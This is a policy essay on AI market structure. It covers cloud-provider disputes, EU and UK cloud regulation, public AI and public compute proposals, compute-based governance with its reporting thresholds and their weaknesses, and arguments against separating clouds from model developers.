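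OpenAI said it would pull its models from Cursor because it could not trust SpaceX to follow its terms of service. It accused Twitter, which now belongs to SpaceX, of breaking an earlier contract, and cited Elon Musk's admission under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* describes the violation as distillation, which means training a model on another developer's model outputs. OpenAI added that it had a greater responsibility to control how customers used Astra, its forthcoming model. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, replied that his company had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure", but said that OpenAI's models served only about 5% of Cursor's traffic.

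OpenAI never carried out the shut-off. On 12 November it extended Cursor's access without setting a new end date, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had by then renamed the product Grok Build. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* reports that the tool keeps OpenAI's models and gains the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. In return, OpenAI got stronger protections on the use of its models and their outputs, though neither company has disclosed the details or the price. According to Clubic, TechCrunch speculates that OpenAI wanted the revenue before its stock market listing, and that SpaceX hoped to win OpenAI as a data-centre customer.

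A neutrality duty for models would probably have covered Anthropic's decision more clearly than OpenAI's. Anthropic publicly objected to who might buy Windsurf, not to anything Windsurf had done. It could still have cited its shortage of computing capacity, and a regulator would then have had to check whether it was cutting other customers equally. OpenAI had evidence of past violations, but by other companies Musk controlled, so a regulator would have had to decide whether an owner's record justifies treating a customer differently. The eventual agreement suggests that OpenAI could protect itself by setting conditions on use, and a well-drafted duty could require developers to try such conditions before refusing service.

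Both tools kept or regained their models without any new law, and the 5% figure suggests that Cursor could have managed without OpenAI, which supports leaving the matter to contracts. But Windsurf got Claude back only after its sale to Anthropic's competitor collapsed, and Cursor had a very wealthy new owner to negotiate for it. A small toolmaker that sold itself to a rival developer might have neither advantage. Its customers could sometimes reach the same model through another company. International Business Times mentions Microsoft's Azure and Amazon's Bedrock as alternative routes for Cursor's users, but Section 101 of the model bill would close those routes.

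### Cloud rules in the European Union and the United Kingdom

European Union law already covers part of what section 102 covers. The Data Act's switching rules, which have applied since 12 September 2025, give cloud customers the right to leave with at most two months' notice. The provider must normally complete the move within 30 days, or within seven months if it can show that 30 days is not technically feasible. Until 12 January 2027 it may charge no more than the switch costs it, and from then on it may charge nothing. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed lighter rules for some custom-made services and for smaller providers with older contracts.

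The Data Act is narrower than the model bill. A provider may still charge a customer at cost for regularly moving data between two clouds, and may impose a penalty for leaving a fixed-term contract early. The switching rules also do not ban credits or volume discounts, and they do not govern how providers allocate scarce chips.

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) could go further. It places special duties on "gatekeepers", large companies that other businesses depend on to reach their customers. In November 2025 the Commission opened inquiries into whether Amazon Web Services and Azure should count as gatekeepers and whether the DMA's existing duties suit cloud services. On 25 June 2026 it preliminarily concluded that both services should count as gatekeepers, even though neither meets the usual thresholds for users and revenue (The News International, *EU names AWS, Azure gatekeepers under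 Digital Markets Act*, 2026).

The Commission had not announced a final decision by 30 November 2026. That day, CNA's *Amazon, Microsoft cloud units to fall under new onerous Big Tech gatekeeper* reported, citing two people with direct knowledge, that the Commission would designate both services within weeks and add new conditions to the existing duties. The two companies would then have six months to comply, according to The Business Times' *Microsoft, Amazon cloud arms set to face deeper scrutiny*. Amazon argues that European customers have plenty of choice, and Microsoft complains that the inquiry ignores Google's growing cloud business.

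The designation would cover interoperability, customer lock-in and self-preferencing (favouring one's own products). It might not settle the case of the 10,000 chips, because the DMA's existing rule on self-preferencing was written for rankings, such as search results, and does not mention the allocation of computing capacity. The outcome depends largely on the new conditions, which CNA's sources declined to describe.

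In the United Kingdom, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) finished an investigation of the cloud market in July 2025. It concluded that exit fees and technical obstacles were keeping customers from switching providers, and that Microsoft's licensing terms put Amazon and Google at a disadvantage by making Microsoft software more expensive to run on their clouds. The final decision imposed no remedies, but it recommended that the CMA give priority in early 2026 to investigating Amazon and Microsoft under newer legislation, which lets the CMA set conduct rules for companies it has designated as having "strategic market status".

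The CMA did not find that committed-spend discounts were harming competition. This is awkward for section 102, which would ban them completely.

### Discounts, credits and small customers

An obvious economic objection to banning discounts and credits is that the customers the bill is meant to protect could pay more. The effect on each customer depends on which practice they benefit from now.

Suppose large customers buy 80% of a provider's chip-hours at $2 each and small customers buy the rest at $3. A uniform price of $2.20 would bring in the same revenue if everyone bought as much as before. Small customers would save 80 cents per chip-hour and large ones would pay 20 cents more. But a startup that had been getting credits for 10,000 free chip-hours would have to pay $22,000. Banning volume discounts could help small companies, but banning credits would hurt the newest of them.

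Discounts can also reflect real savings. A provider that knows a customer will stay for three years takes less risk when it builds a data centre, and may borrow more cheaply. Without a discount, customers would have little reason to commit for that long, and the provider might build less or charge everyone more. The ban would also apply to young cloud companies such as CoreWeave, whose best way to win a customer from Amazon may be a special offer.

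Publishing every price can also weaken competition. In 1993, Denmark's competition authority began publishing the prices that individual concrete suppliers charged, hoping to help buyers. Albæk, Møllgaard and Overgaard (1997) found that prices rose by 15–20% within a year, probably because each supplier could now see when another undercut it. The same could happen in the cloud market, which also has a few large sellers, although cloud services vary much more than concrete does.

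Supporters of the ban can reply that a startup may end up paying for its free credits many times over. If it builds its product on one provider's tools, moving to another cloud when the credits run out can take months of engineering work. Providers could still compete by cutting prices for everybody. Private discounts have also hurt competition before, when the railways' secret rebates to Standard Oil helped it drive smaller refiners out of business.

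These replies support a ban on secret or selective discounts better than a ban on all discounts. Congress could drop the specific prohibition and rely on the general rule of equal treatment. A provider could then publish a schedule of discounts and offer the same discount to every customer who made the same commitment. Regulators would still have to check the highest tier, because a provider could set its threshold so high that only the provider's own affiliate qualified.

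## The case for public compute and publicly built models

A public option would give the companies that already sell computing a government competitor, whereas separation and neutrality duties would regulate those companies. Supporters often call the idea "public AI". The Public AI Network (2024), a coalition that promotes the idea, credits the phrase to a 2023 essay by the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders.

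Supporters disagree about what counts as public. Sitaraman and Parek (2025), in *The Global Rise of Public AI*, count only what governments build, at any layer from chips to applications. The Public AI Network requires that everyone can use the result free or at cost, that the public has ultimate control, and that the funding is permanent. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, also includes publicly minded work by companies and charities. It asks for antitrust action as well as public money (Tech Brew, 2024).

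### What advocates expect from a public option

Advocates expect a public option to hold down private prices. The Public AI Network argues that large companies will have to behave fairly if customers can always turn to a cheap, good public provider. Sitaraman and Pascal (2024), in *The National Security Case for Public AI*, think a public option would restrain prices even if only government agencies could use it, because a contractor would know the agency could do the job itself. They compare AI to defence contracting, where the US government keeps hiring the same few companies despite delays and cost overruns.

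A public cluster's effect on private prices depends on its size. Suppose private clouds charge $3 per chip-hour and a public cluster charges its cost, $2. If the cluster has 1,000 chips and customers want 50,000, it fills up and everyone else still pays $3. The private clouds have no reason to cut their prices until the cluster can take a noticeable share of their business. The argument that public compute lowers prices is more convincing for government contracts, since an agency that needs 1,000 chips could credibly threaten to buy its own.

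A public option could also serve people the market neglects. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) reports that AI Sweden trained its GPT-SW3 model because ChatGPT performed poorly in Swedish and other Nordic languages. India plans public models for languages that private developers are unlikely to support. Natalie Foster, president of the US campaign group Economic Security Project, wants public computing to serve entrepreneurs as well as researchers and agencies. In CalMatters' *If California actually wants to lead on AI*, she describes it as a complement to private clouds for people who can't afford them.

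The remaining argument is about expertise. Sitaraman and Pascal argue that outsourcing has weakened the US government's ability to judge what it buys. They want it to hire its own AI engineers, who would build public systems and notice when a contractor was overcharging. Harvard's Ash Center makes a similar recommendation. Lockwood, who works in AI infrastructure, complains in *A critique of the call for public AI* (2024) that papers like Sitaraman and Pascal's are full of misunderstandings and ideas that are six months out of date. If he is right, the government would need those engineers before it could run a public cloud competently.

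### Four designs

People use "public AI" to mean at least four designs, which give control to different people. The rules of individual programmes vary, so the last column of the table is based on who operates the machines. Any operator knows who is using its chips, how many chips they are using and for how long. The contract and the technical setup determine whether the operator can also read a user's data and programs.

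| Design | Who owns the chips | Who decides on access | Who can see what is run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vouchers for private clouds | Cloud providers | A public agency chooses the recipients, within the providers' terms of service | The provider; the agency knows mainly what recipients report |
| Publicly owned clusters | A government, university or public consortium | The owner, or a committee it appoints | The cluster's operator |
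| Publicly trained models | A public body or a private cloud | The public body that owns the model | Whoever runs the model; no single operator if anyone can download it |
| A public service that runs models for users | The service or a cloud it rents from | The service | The service, which receives every request |

A voucher lets a researcher use a private cloud at public expense. The main US programme, the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot, is similar. Sitaraman and Parek reported in 2025 that most of its resources were donations, including computing from Amazon and model access from OpenAI and Anthropic. India instead subsidises the price of computing. Ten companies offered more than 18,000 chips at a discount for an initial three years, and they retain ownership of the chips.

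The government pays for the machines themselves in a publicly owned cluster. Japan's ABCI system is open to companies as well as public researchers. New York State provides much of the money for Empire AI and relies on scientists at partner universities to make the technical decisions.

A model and the chips that trained it can have different owners. The United Arab Emirates has a publicly owned model, Falcon, but relies on private companies for computing capacity. Conversely, an international research collaboration built BLOOM on a French public supercomputer.

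Tan and colleagues argue that governments neglect the fourth design, a service that runs models. Research funders sometimes pay to train a model but rarely to keep it running. One exception is the US National Deep Inference Fabric, which runs open-weight models on shared hardware and lets researchers examine and alter their internal workings. In *Public AI is the new multilateralism*, Taylor and Tan describe another service, the nonprofit Public AI Inference Utility, which offers web access to the Swiss model Apertus and other open models.

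### Buying chips under the Defense Production Act

Congress could fund a public cloud in the ordinary way. Dodge (2024), in *Creating a Public Cloud through the Defense Production Act*, explains how a president could start one without waiting for Congress. The 1950 Act lets the president intervene in the economy to secure supplies needed for national defence.

Title III of the Act would let the president buy AI chips. The president would first have to declare that the chips are essential to national defence, that industry would not otherwise supply enough, and that buying them under the Act is the cheapest, fastest and most practical solution. Congress must also approve any action above $50 million. But the president can waive all these requirements in a national emergency, or by determining that a shortage would severely impair national defence, and Dodge notes that presidents often do.

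Title I of the Defense Production Act would let the government get chips before other buyers, because the president can order a manufacturer to fill government contracts first. The Biden administration used this power for infant formula ingredients in 2022. Section 102 of the Vanderbilt model bill would forbid a cloud provider to give its own affiliate this kind of priority. Dodge accepts that using Title I this way could displace other important uses of scarce chips in the short term.

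The fund that pays for purchases under the Act could cover only a pilot, because it may hold at most $750 million, apart from the current year's appropriation. Dodge puts the price of an Nvidia H100 at up to $30,000. At that price, $750 million would buy 25,000 of them, with nothing left for buildings, networking or electricity. Reflection, the startup that rents chips from SpaceX, will pay the same amount over five months. Dodge therefore asks Congress to raise the limits, as it has done for materials such as radiation-hardened electronics. Meanwhile, the president could launch a pilot by executive order, perhaps by expanding NAIRR. The cloud would mainly serve the government at first and open to the public later.

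That later step has the weakest legal basis. In 2003 Congress widened the Act's definition of national defence to include protecting critical infrastructure, including computer systems, and this supports building a cloud for government agencies. But Title III covers purchases "for Government use or resale", and it is unclear whether renting computing time to startups counts as either. A court that read the Act narrowly could stop the expansion, much as a court struck down the FCC's net neutrality rules.

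### Research without a company's consent

The main attraction of public compute for AI safety is that independent researchers could study dangerous AI behaviour without a company's permission. Stella Biderman, who runs the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, told Marketplace that companies may avoid publishing research that could expose them to regulation or lawsuits. She compared them to tobacco companies that knew about lung cancer and oil companies that knew about climate change, but said that AI companies may or may not know of similar dangers.

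EleutherAI wanted to study how to prevent a model from giving users instructions for making bioweapons. It built its own models from scratch because outsiders cannot freely experiment on the inner workings of commercial frontier models. Someone with ordinary access to a commercial model can test whether it refuses a dangerous request, but can't change how the developer trained it. A group that trains its own models can make two versions that differ in one respect, such as the training data, and compare their responses.

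This independence is incomplete. EleutherAI doesn't need a model developer's consent, but it relies on grants and on cloud services donated by providers that may own or fund model developers themselves. Donations to NAIRR create the same problem, because a company could stop giving compute to researchers who embarrassed it. A publicly owned cluster would remove that risk.

The gap in scale between universities and companies is harder to fix. Russell Wald of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI told Marketplace that even the best-equipped universities typically have a few hundred advanced chips, while the largest companies have hundreds of thousands. A safeguard that works in a small model may fail in a much larger one, and a small model may lack the dangerous abilities researchers most need to study. Sitaraman and Pascal therefore want the government to have enough computing capacity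 for public employees and outside nonprofit researchers to build and test frontier models. That would cost far more than a university cluster and add another developer of potentially dangerous models.

A cheaper option would be to let researchers study existing open-weight models on public machines, as the National Deep Inference Fabric does. They could then examine a model much larger than any they could afford to train. But public machines would not give them access to closed models, so checking what OpenAI or Anthropic has built would still require the company's cooperation or a law that compelled it.

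### Publicly owned models with closed weights

Public ownership of a model is separate from open release of its weights. A government can keep its model's weights private, while Meta, a private company, owns its Llama models but lets anyone who accepts the licence download them. Tan and colleagues warn against equating open source with a public good, partly because Meta could tighten the licence or stop releasing models. Many users of open models depended on Meta's decisions in May 2025, when one Llama model had about 6 million downloads a month, compared with 900,000 for EleutherAI's Pythia and 29,000 for a model from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI.

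A government could instead offer a model only through a supervised service, keeping the weights on machines that a public body controls. Users would register to send requests. The operator could block certain requests, keep records, suspend users and withdraw the model if someone discovered a dangerous ability. Approved researchers could get deeper access on the service's own machines, much as some statistics offices let researchers analyse confidential records without taking copies away. In *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) regards controlled interfaces and withheld weights as governance tools, alongside licences and community rules.

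Sitaraman and Pascal describe an even more restrictive version. They take no side in the general debate over open and closed models, but they argue that if a superintelligent system ever appears, public employees rather than corporate engineers should be the first to deal with it. They expect the government would keep such a system in a closed, classified facility, so the public would own the model but have no access to it.

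Supervising users would not work if they could get the same weights elsewhere. If the Public AI Inference Utility suspended someone for misusing an open model, that person could download the model and run it on rented chips. But if the weights were closed, the people a public model should serve couldn't inspect it fully, adapt it for themselves or keep a copy in case a later government shut down the service. This is hard to reconcile with the Public AI Network's demand for permanent public goods. The service would also receive every question users asked, which is a serious concern when a government runs it.

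### Does the money go back to the hyperscalers?

Critics object, largely correctly, that vouchers return public money to the companies that public AI is supposed to challenge. If an agency gives researchers $100 million to spend on private clouds, that money goes to the cloud companies, and the researchers learn to depend on their tools. Sitaraman and Parek warn that outsourcing can entrench dominant companies, and Sitaraman and Pascal say that NAIRR is "not truly public". Donations from companies avoid spending public money but still attract future customers, and section 102's ban on free cloud credits might prohibit some donations.

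The best argument for vouchers is that researchers can use a private cloud long before the government has built a data centre. Agencies could also set better terms by letting researchers spend vouchers with smaller cloud companies, or by inviting competing bids as India did. But India favoured the lowest bids, and critics worried that companies would supply chips near the end of their useful lives.

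A government that built its own cluster could avoid paying the hyperscalers, but it would still have to pay the chip designers. If it bought 25,000 H100s under Dodge's plan, the $750 million would go to Nvidia or its resellers. Dawn, a public supercomputer in Cambridge, uses Intel chips partly because its designers wanted to avoid depending on Nvidia's software. *After the AI Crash*, a March 2026 paper listed on the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Governing Artificial Intelligence* page, suggests converting stranded data centres into a public cloud if the AI boom collapses. The government would presumably pay much less for them than it would today, but it can't plan a research programme around a crash.

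Tan and colleagues acknowledge that even a public service running open models would benefit Meta and other companies that release them. That seems acceptable if the service also gives people without chips a usable model. The benefit to large companies is, however, a good reason to treat vouchers as a temporary measure while a government builds its own capacity.

### Would a public model serve the government of the day?

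A government that owns a model could also use it to monitor critics, shape what citizens read or favour its own policies. Sitaraman and Pascal concede that the US government has abused its powers before, including by spying on civil rights leaders. They want strict privacy rules and independent oversight, and argue that Congress, the courts and the press can hold a public developer to account more easily than a private one. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU), also mentions citizen assemblies and public oversight boards. Tan and colleagues suggest funding nonprofits or creating a body that several countries own, so that no single government could direct it.

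Recent uses of the Defense Production Act make the objection harder to dismiss. Dodge argued in 2024 that a public cloud would serve the Act's aim of supporting renewable energy. In March 2026 he co-wrote *Trump Wields the Defense Production Act to Promote Fossil Fuels* (Tucker and Dodge 2026). A month earlier, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had threatened to invoke the Act against Anthropic unless it accepted the Pentagon's terms (The Volokh Conspiracy, *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and the Defense Production Act*, 2026). If a president used the Act to create a public cloud, the next president would inherit both the cloud and the precedent.

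The threat to Anthropic also shows that private ownership does not protect a developer from political pressure. But a private company can refuse and go to court, while the head of a public agency who refuses may be fired. Keeping private alternatives reduces the danger because people who distrust the public model can use another one, though this is little help to someone whose benefit claim an agency assesses with the public model.

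If the government both supplied safety researchers' chips and used the model they were studying, it would have the same reason as a company to discourage bad news about the model. It could do this by cutting the budget, without censoring anyone. A public cluster would be safer for researchers if its funding lasted beyond the next election and scientists outside the government decided who could use it. Empire AI partly meets the second condition because it relies on its partner universities.

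## The case for governing AI through concentrated compute

Public compute would give people more places to train AI models. Advocates of compute governance worry instead that few people outside the leading companies know who is training the most capable models. They think a government can find out most easily by tracking the chips.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) compares compute with the data, algorithms and skilled people that developers also need. Anyone can copy data and algorithms once they are public, and talent is hard to measure, let alone restrict. Chips, by contrast, are physical objects with finite capacity.

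Governments usually regulate a product when companies sell or use it. Sastry and colleagues expect similar rules for AI, but doubt they would be enough for the most dangerous models, because a thief could copy a finished model and run it almost anywhere. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, writes that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The weights of the leading open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies extreme risks from AI, concludes that governments would find it far easier to prevent the training of a dangerous model than to contain the model afterwards.

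### Four properties of compute

Large AI data centres are hard to hide. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling, and its owner needs building permits and a large grid connection. A government could use satellite images and power records to list the places where someone could train a frontier model. The list might miss a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, and it would not show what anyone was computing at the listed sites.

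Compute is also excludable, because whoever holds a chip can disconnect a user. So a government can order a provider to cut off a developer that breaks the rules. Ideas are much harder to withhold. In the 1970s the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

Officials can measure compute by counting chips and multiplying by their speed. They can then set a threshold above which developers must report their work, without judging how good the developers' researchers are.

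The last property is a concentrated supply chain. TSMC makes most of the advanced AI chips, using extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. By comparison, Sastry and colleagues note that each of the goods covered by the main nuclear export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. With so few companies involved, a government could record advanced chips as they leave the factory, or restrict their export.

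Sastry and colleagues group the possible uses of these properties under visibility, enforcement and allocation. Allocation means steering compute towards particular people or purposes, for example by subsidising computing for researchers or setting up a joint international AI project. On this definition, the public compute programmes that antimonopoly writers want are a form of compute governance.

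Only the fourth property depends directly on how many companies there are. If Congress separated clouds from models, a cluster of 20,000 chips would draw as much power under a new owner as it did before. Concentration mainly makes the other three properties easier for officials to use, because they have fewer companies to deal with. Concentration is also greatest at TSMC and ASML, which the Vanderbilt model bill would leave alone.

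### Four roles for cloud providers

A know-your-customer rule would require compute providers to identify their customers. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes four broader roles for providers and assesses how well they could perform each with the technology of early 2024.

| Role | What the provider does | How feasible it is |
|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protects models and data from theft | Adequate against opportunists, inadequate against state-backed hackers |
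| Record keeper | Keeps records of who used how much compute | Largely in place, because providers need the records for billing |
| Verifier | Checks who the customer is and what its chips are doing | Feasible for identity, quantity and broad type of work, but not for the exact data or model |
| Enforcer | Slows or cuts off a customer that breaks the rules | Easy for a whole account, not yet possible for one particular model |

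The roles work best together. Suppose a law requires developers to notify the government before a very large training run. The provider would identify the customer, ask for proof of the notification before releasing the chips, and check afterwards that the customer had used them as described. If not, the provider could alert the regulator or suspend the account. The security role matters because a thief who copied the finished model could avoid all these checks.

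A cloud provider can often tell training from other work without reading the customer's code. Training keeps thousands of chips steadily busy and moves data among them in regular patterns, with little traffic to the internet. In one test, software looking for such patterns identified the type of AI work with 95% accuracy, but researchers had run most of the jobs themselves, under more controlled conditions than those in a commercial cloud.

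Even with a 5% error rate, if a provider had 1,000 large jobs and 10 were reportable, the software would flag nine or ten of those and about 50 that weren't reportable. Heim and colleagues therefore suggest combining the software with customers' declarations and following up the doubtful cases. For more detailed questions, such as which data a developer used, they suggest confidential computing, in which the hardware certifies one fact about a job and reveals nothing else. Nobody had fully tested this for AI oversight when they wrote.

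### Finding a run of 10²⁶ operations

The 2023 US executive order on AI required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (a one followed by 26 zeros). Suppose each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, which is about 40% of an H100's rated speed. The run then needs

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds.

That would take 30,000 chips 8.3 million seconds, or about 96 days. Heim and colleagues assume each chip does less useful work and estimate around 60,000 H100s running for 90 days.

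No provider could overlook a customer with a run this large, and its sales staff would know about the run long before any monitoring software detected it. The run takes about 69 million chip-hours, which would cost $208 million at $3 per chip-hour. The provider would have to reserve tens of thousands of chips on one fast network for more than three months, and the chips alone would draw about 38 megawatts.

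The same arithmetic rules out almost every other customer. A customer that rents 1,000 of these chips for 96 days can perform at most 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a thirtieth of the threshold, so the provider doesn't need to inspect its work. For the few customers above the threshold, the bill shows only that a reportable run was possible. They might instead have been training several smaller models or answering chatbot requests, so the provider would still need to check the type of work.

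Sastry and colleagues reassured readers in 2024 that no university lab or startup would be buying compute on this scale. That was no longer true by 2026, when the startup Reflection agreed to pay SpaceX enough rent to cover the $208 million run in about six weeks.

### Splitting the run

A developer could try to avoid notice by dividing its training among several providers, but whether this works depends on what the reporting rule measures. Suppose one rule makes providers report any customer that uses 10²⁶ operations in total, and another makes them report any customer whose chips do 10¹⁹ useful operations a second. The 30,000 chips in the example do 1.2 × 10¹⁹ useful operations a second, which is above the second threshold.

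| Arrangement | What each provider sees | Caught by the total? | Caught by the speed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One provider for 96 days | 30,000 chips, 10²⁶ operations | Yes | Yes |
| Three providers in turn, 32 days each | 30,000 chips, 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations | No | Yes |
| Three providers at once for 96 days | 10,000 chips, 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations | No | No |

A developer using three providers in turn would save the half-trained model every month or so and continue training it elsewhere. This is why Heim and colleagues want providers to measure computing speed as well as total compute. Using three providers at once would defeat both rules unless the providers compared their records. But the providers are competitors, and Heim and colleagues acknowledge that exchanging customer details could raise antitrust problems. A regulator could collect the records instead, provided it could tell when three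 customers with different names were the same developer.

Heim and colleagues argue that splitting a training run would be impractical because a developer would need more than ten providers. They reason that each new generation of models takes about ten times as much compute as the last, so the next one would far exceed a threshold set just above today's models. This is persuasive for a run of 10²⁷ operations, which would require eleven providers that could each spare about 27,000 chips for 96 days. Few companies in the world could do that, and this is where concentration in the cloud market helps oversight most directly. But a run of 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations needs only two providers, so the argument is weaker for a developer slightly behind the leaders.

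### Compute thresholds in law

President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, but other laws use the same method. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk. Its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model for serious risks and report serious incidents. California's 2025 law on frontier AI applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A compute threshold serves as a first filter. *What role can compute play in AI governance*, from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, describes it as a proxy for which systems need extra testing.

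The difference between the two thresholds matters for detection because a run of 10²⁵ operations takes 96 days on 3,000 chips, which many more providers could supply. Both laws place the duty on the developer and do not require its cloud provider to confirm the figures. The US Commerce Department proposed in 2024 that cloud providers report foreign customers' largest training runs, which would have added an outside check on some developers.

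The revoked order also shows how easily a threshold can miss the clusters it is meant to cover. It required companies to report clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s at the rated speed used above. The 30,000-chip cluster could train a reportable model in just over three months, but it would have been well below that threshold.

### How thresholds lose their effect

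Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If training a model now takes 30,000 chips running for 96 days, the low estimate implies that in two years an equally capable model will need about 3,300 chips over the same period, and the high estimate implies about eight. A regulator can plan for the low estimate, but the high one would make the threshold useless soon after it became law.

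Sastry and colleagues reply that the most capable models of each period will still need the most compute, so a threshold that rises with the frontier can catch new abilities where they first appear. A rising threshold works well if the main risk is that one developer gets far ahead of everyone else. But a model that can help someone make a biological weapon remains dangerous after better models exist, and every year more people can afford to train one like it.

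Algorithmic progress may depend on large amounts of compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) points out that researchers must run experiments, some of them on large models, to develop better methods. Limiting access to chips might therefore slow the algorithmic progress that makes such limits less effective, though it would hardly affect methods that are already public.

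Developers can also build on existing models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller set of data, typically takes less than 1% of the original compute. For the model in the example, that is less than a day on the same chips. Distillation from an existing model can give a developer comparable abilities with much less compute. Sara Hooker, an AI researcher quoted in the paper, calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

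Training thresholds also don't count the compute that developers use after training. A finished model often gives better answers if it reasons for longer, or if it produces many answers and a program picks the best. *Beyond Training* (2026) treats this as a separate loophole from algorithmic efficiency, because the model becomes more capable without any more training. A threshold for run-time compute would not be a lasting solution either, since more efficient models would soon need less of it.

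Barnett worries less about cases where a dangerous amount of reasoning needs a large cluster, because regulators might already be monitoring the cluster. But they would have to pick out the dangerous use from much ordinary commercial use. According to Sastry and colleagues, Amazon's cloud division had already estimated that running models, rather than training them, made up 90% of its AI work.

Distributed training could weaken the link between large models and large data centres. Chips normally exchange results constantly during training, so developers keep them close together. Methods that needed less communication would let a developer use many small clusters instead. If regulators ignored clusters below 1,000 chips, about 30 such clusters could together complete the 96-day run, or 60 if slow connections halved their speed. In 2024, Sastry and colleagues considered it infeasible to train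 models on large numbers of scattered gaming chips. Two years later, Barnett treats distributed training as something governments should prepare for. He suggests that governments could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters or have internet providers look for unusual data traffic, though a skilled developer might disguise that traffic.

Most of the world's AI computing power is still in relatively few large data centres, according to Barnett. But he warns that the number of untracked chips can matter more than their share. If the world had 10 million chips like those in the example and regulators tracked 99% of them, the 100,000 untracked chips would be enough for three runs of 10²⁶ operations at once.

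### Developers that own their data centres

Google, Meta and some other large developers don't need an outside cloud provider. SpaceX rents chips to Reflection and can check what Reflection does with them, but no outside provider checks how SpaceX trains Grok.

Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to a company that supplies compute only to itself. They acknowledge that such a company has a strong incentive to report falsely, and suggest protecting whistleblowers and sending in inspectors. They also suggest using antitrust law to limit the partnerships between cloud companies and developers that create the strongest incentives to collude. Supporters of structural separation want much the same limits, though for a different reason.

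### Privacy, abuse of power and entrenched incumbents

Advocates of compute governance have written at length about its risks. Sastry and colleagues warn that governments could use it to invade privacy, suppress dissent and protect powerful companies. Five of the 19 authors worked at OpenAI, so the paper's treatment of incumbents deserves particular attention.

Records of computing can compromise the privacy of people and companies. A competitor might learn from even a simple usage report how much compute a successful model took, and a government database of such reports would attract spies. Sastry and colleagues would therefore exempt consumer hardware and small-scale computing. They estimate that AI data-centre chips made up less than 1% of the high-end chips produced in 2022, and about one in 400,000 of all chips. Providers could also rely mostly on billing records they already keep.

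Some of the enforcement ideas would give officials a lot of power. A regulator might be able to disable chips remotely, or several parties might have to approve a large training run before the chips would start. Hackers could take over a remote switch, and joint approval would let any one party block useful research. Sastry and colleagues think such measures may be justified only where the expected harm is extreme. They want legal limits on what regulators may demand, judicial review, whistleblower protection and a review of the thresholds at least once a year. The Pentagon's threat against Anthropic shows why these limits would need to be in place before a government gained control over compute.

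Oversight could also strengthen the largest companies. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that compliance costs may keep smaller providers out of the market and leave more power with the hyperscalers. But they expect a limited effect on competition, because the duties would apply only to providers that can host runs costing tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. That limit is more reassuring for a small local cloud company than for one like CoreWeave, which competes with Amazon and Microsoft to host runs of that size and has less money to spend on compliance.

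The promise to leave small users alone may be the hardest to keep. At the lowest estimate of algorithmic progress, a model that takes 30,000 chips today would take about 370 in four years. The best-equipped universities already have about that many, so a regulator that wanted to keep control of that level of ability would have to monitor universities. Sastry and colleagues would rather give up that control. They accept that risky abilities will spread to hardware nobody can govern, and want society to use the large, governable clusters to prepare defences first. Barnett thinks lasting restraint would probably also require restricting research into more efficient algorithms. One way to enforce the restrictions would be to track the researchers and interview them regularly about their work.

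## The case for leaving the industry's structure alone

Separation, neutrality duties, public compute and chip controls would all give governments more say in how the AI industry works. Some economists, trade groups and free-market institutes think most of these measures are unnecessary, because competition is already producing better models at lower prices. *Intense Competition Across the AI Stack* (2025), from the technology trade association CCIA, is typical of this view. CCIA accepts antitrust law as such and would let authorities deal with exclusive partnerships or the hoarding of scarce inputs case by case. But it opposes "blanket prohibitions on vertical integration", which section 101 of the Vanderbilt model bill would impose.

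### Savings from size and joint design

Large model developers can spread the cost of training over more customers, and Vipra and Korinek add that one company can develop several models more cheaply than several companies can develop one each. These savings are a good argument against splitting a model developer in two, but none of the remedies would do that. Structural separation would split companies between layers of the industry, so the argument against it depends on how much a company gains by owning more than one layer.

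The main gain comes from designing the layers together. A chip designer has to decide how much memory a chip will have long before anyone trains a model on it. Google can ask its own researchers what they will need. Separate companies can share their plans too, but each has to worry that the other will exploit it afterwards.

Suppose a cloud company could save an AI developer $500 million by spending $200 million to adapt its chips to the developer's next model. The developer agrees to pay $350 million for the work. But the changes are useless to other customers, so once the chips exist, the developer could offer only $100 million and the cloud company would have little choice but to accept. If the cloud company expects this, it won't adapt the chips, and both companies will lose their share of a $300 million gain. A company that owned both businesses would adapt the chips because it would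 keep the whole gain.

A binding long-term contract can solve the problem, and Anthropic competes well while running its models on chips that Google and Amazon designed. Opponents can fairly object that the model bill would forbid integration and also restrict such contracts, which are the best substitute for it. Section 102 would ban discounts for committed spending, and section 101 might treat a developer as having an interest in a provider if the developer received the provider's confidential plans.

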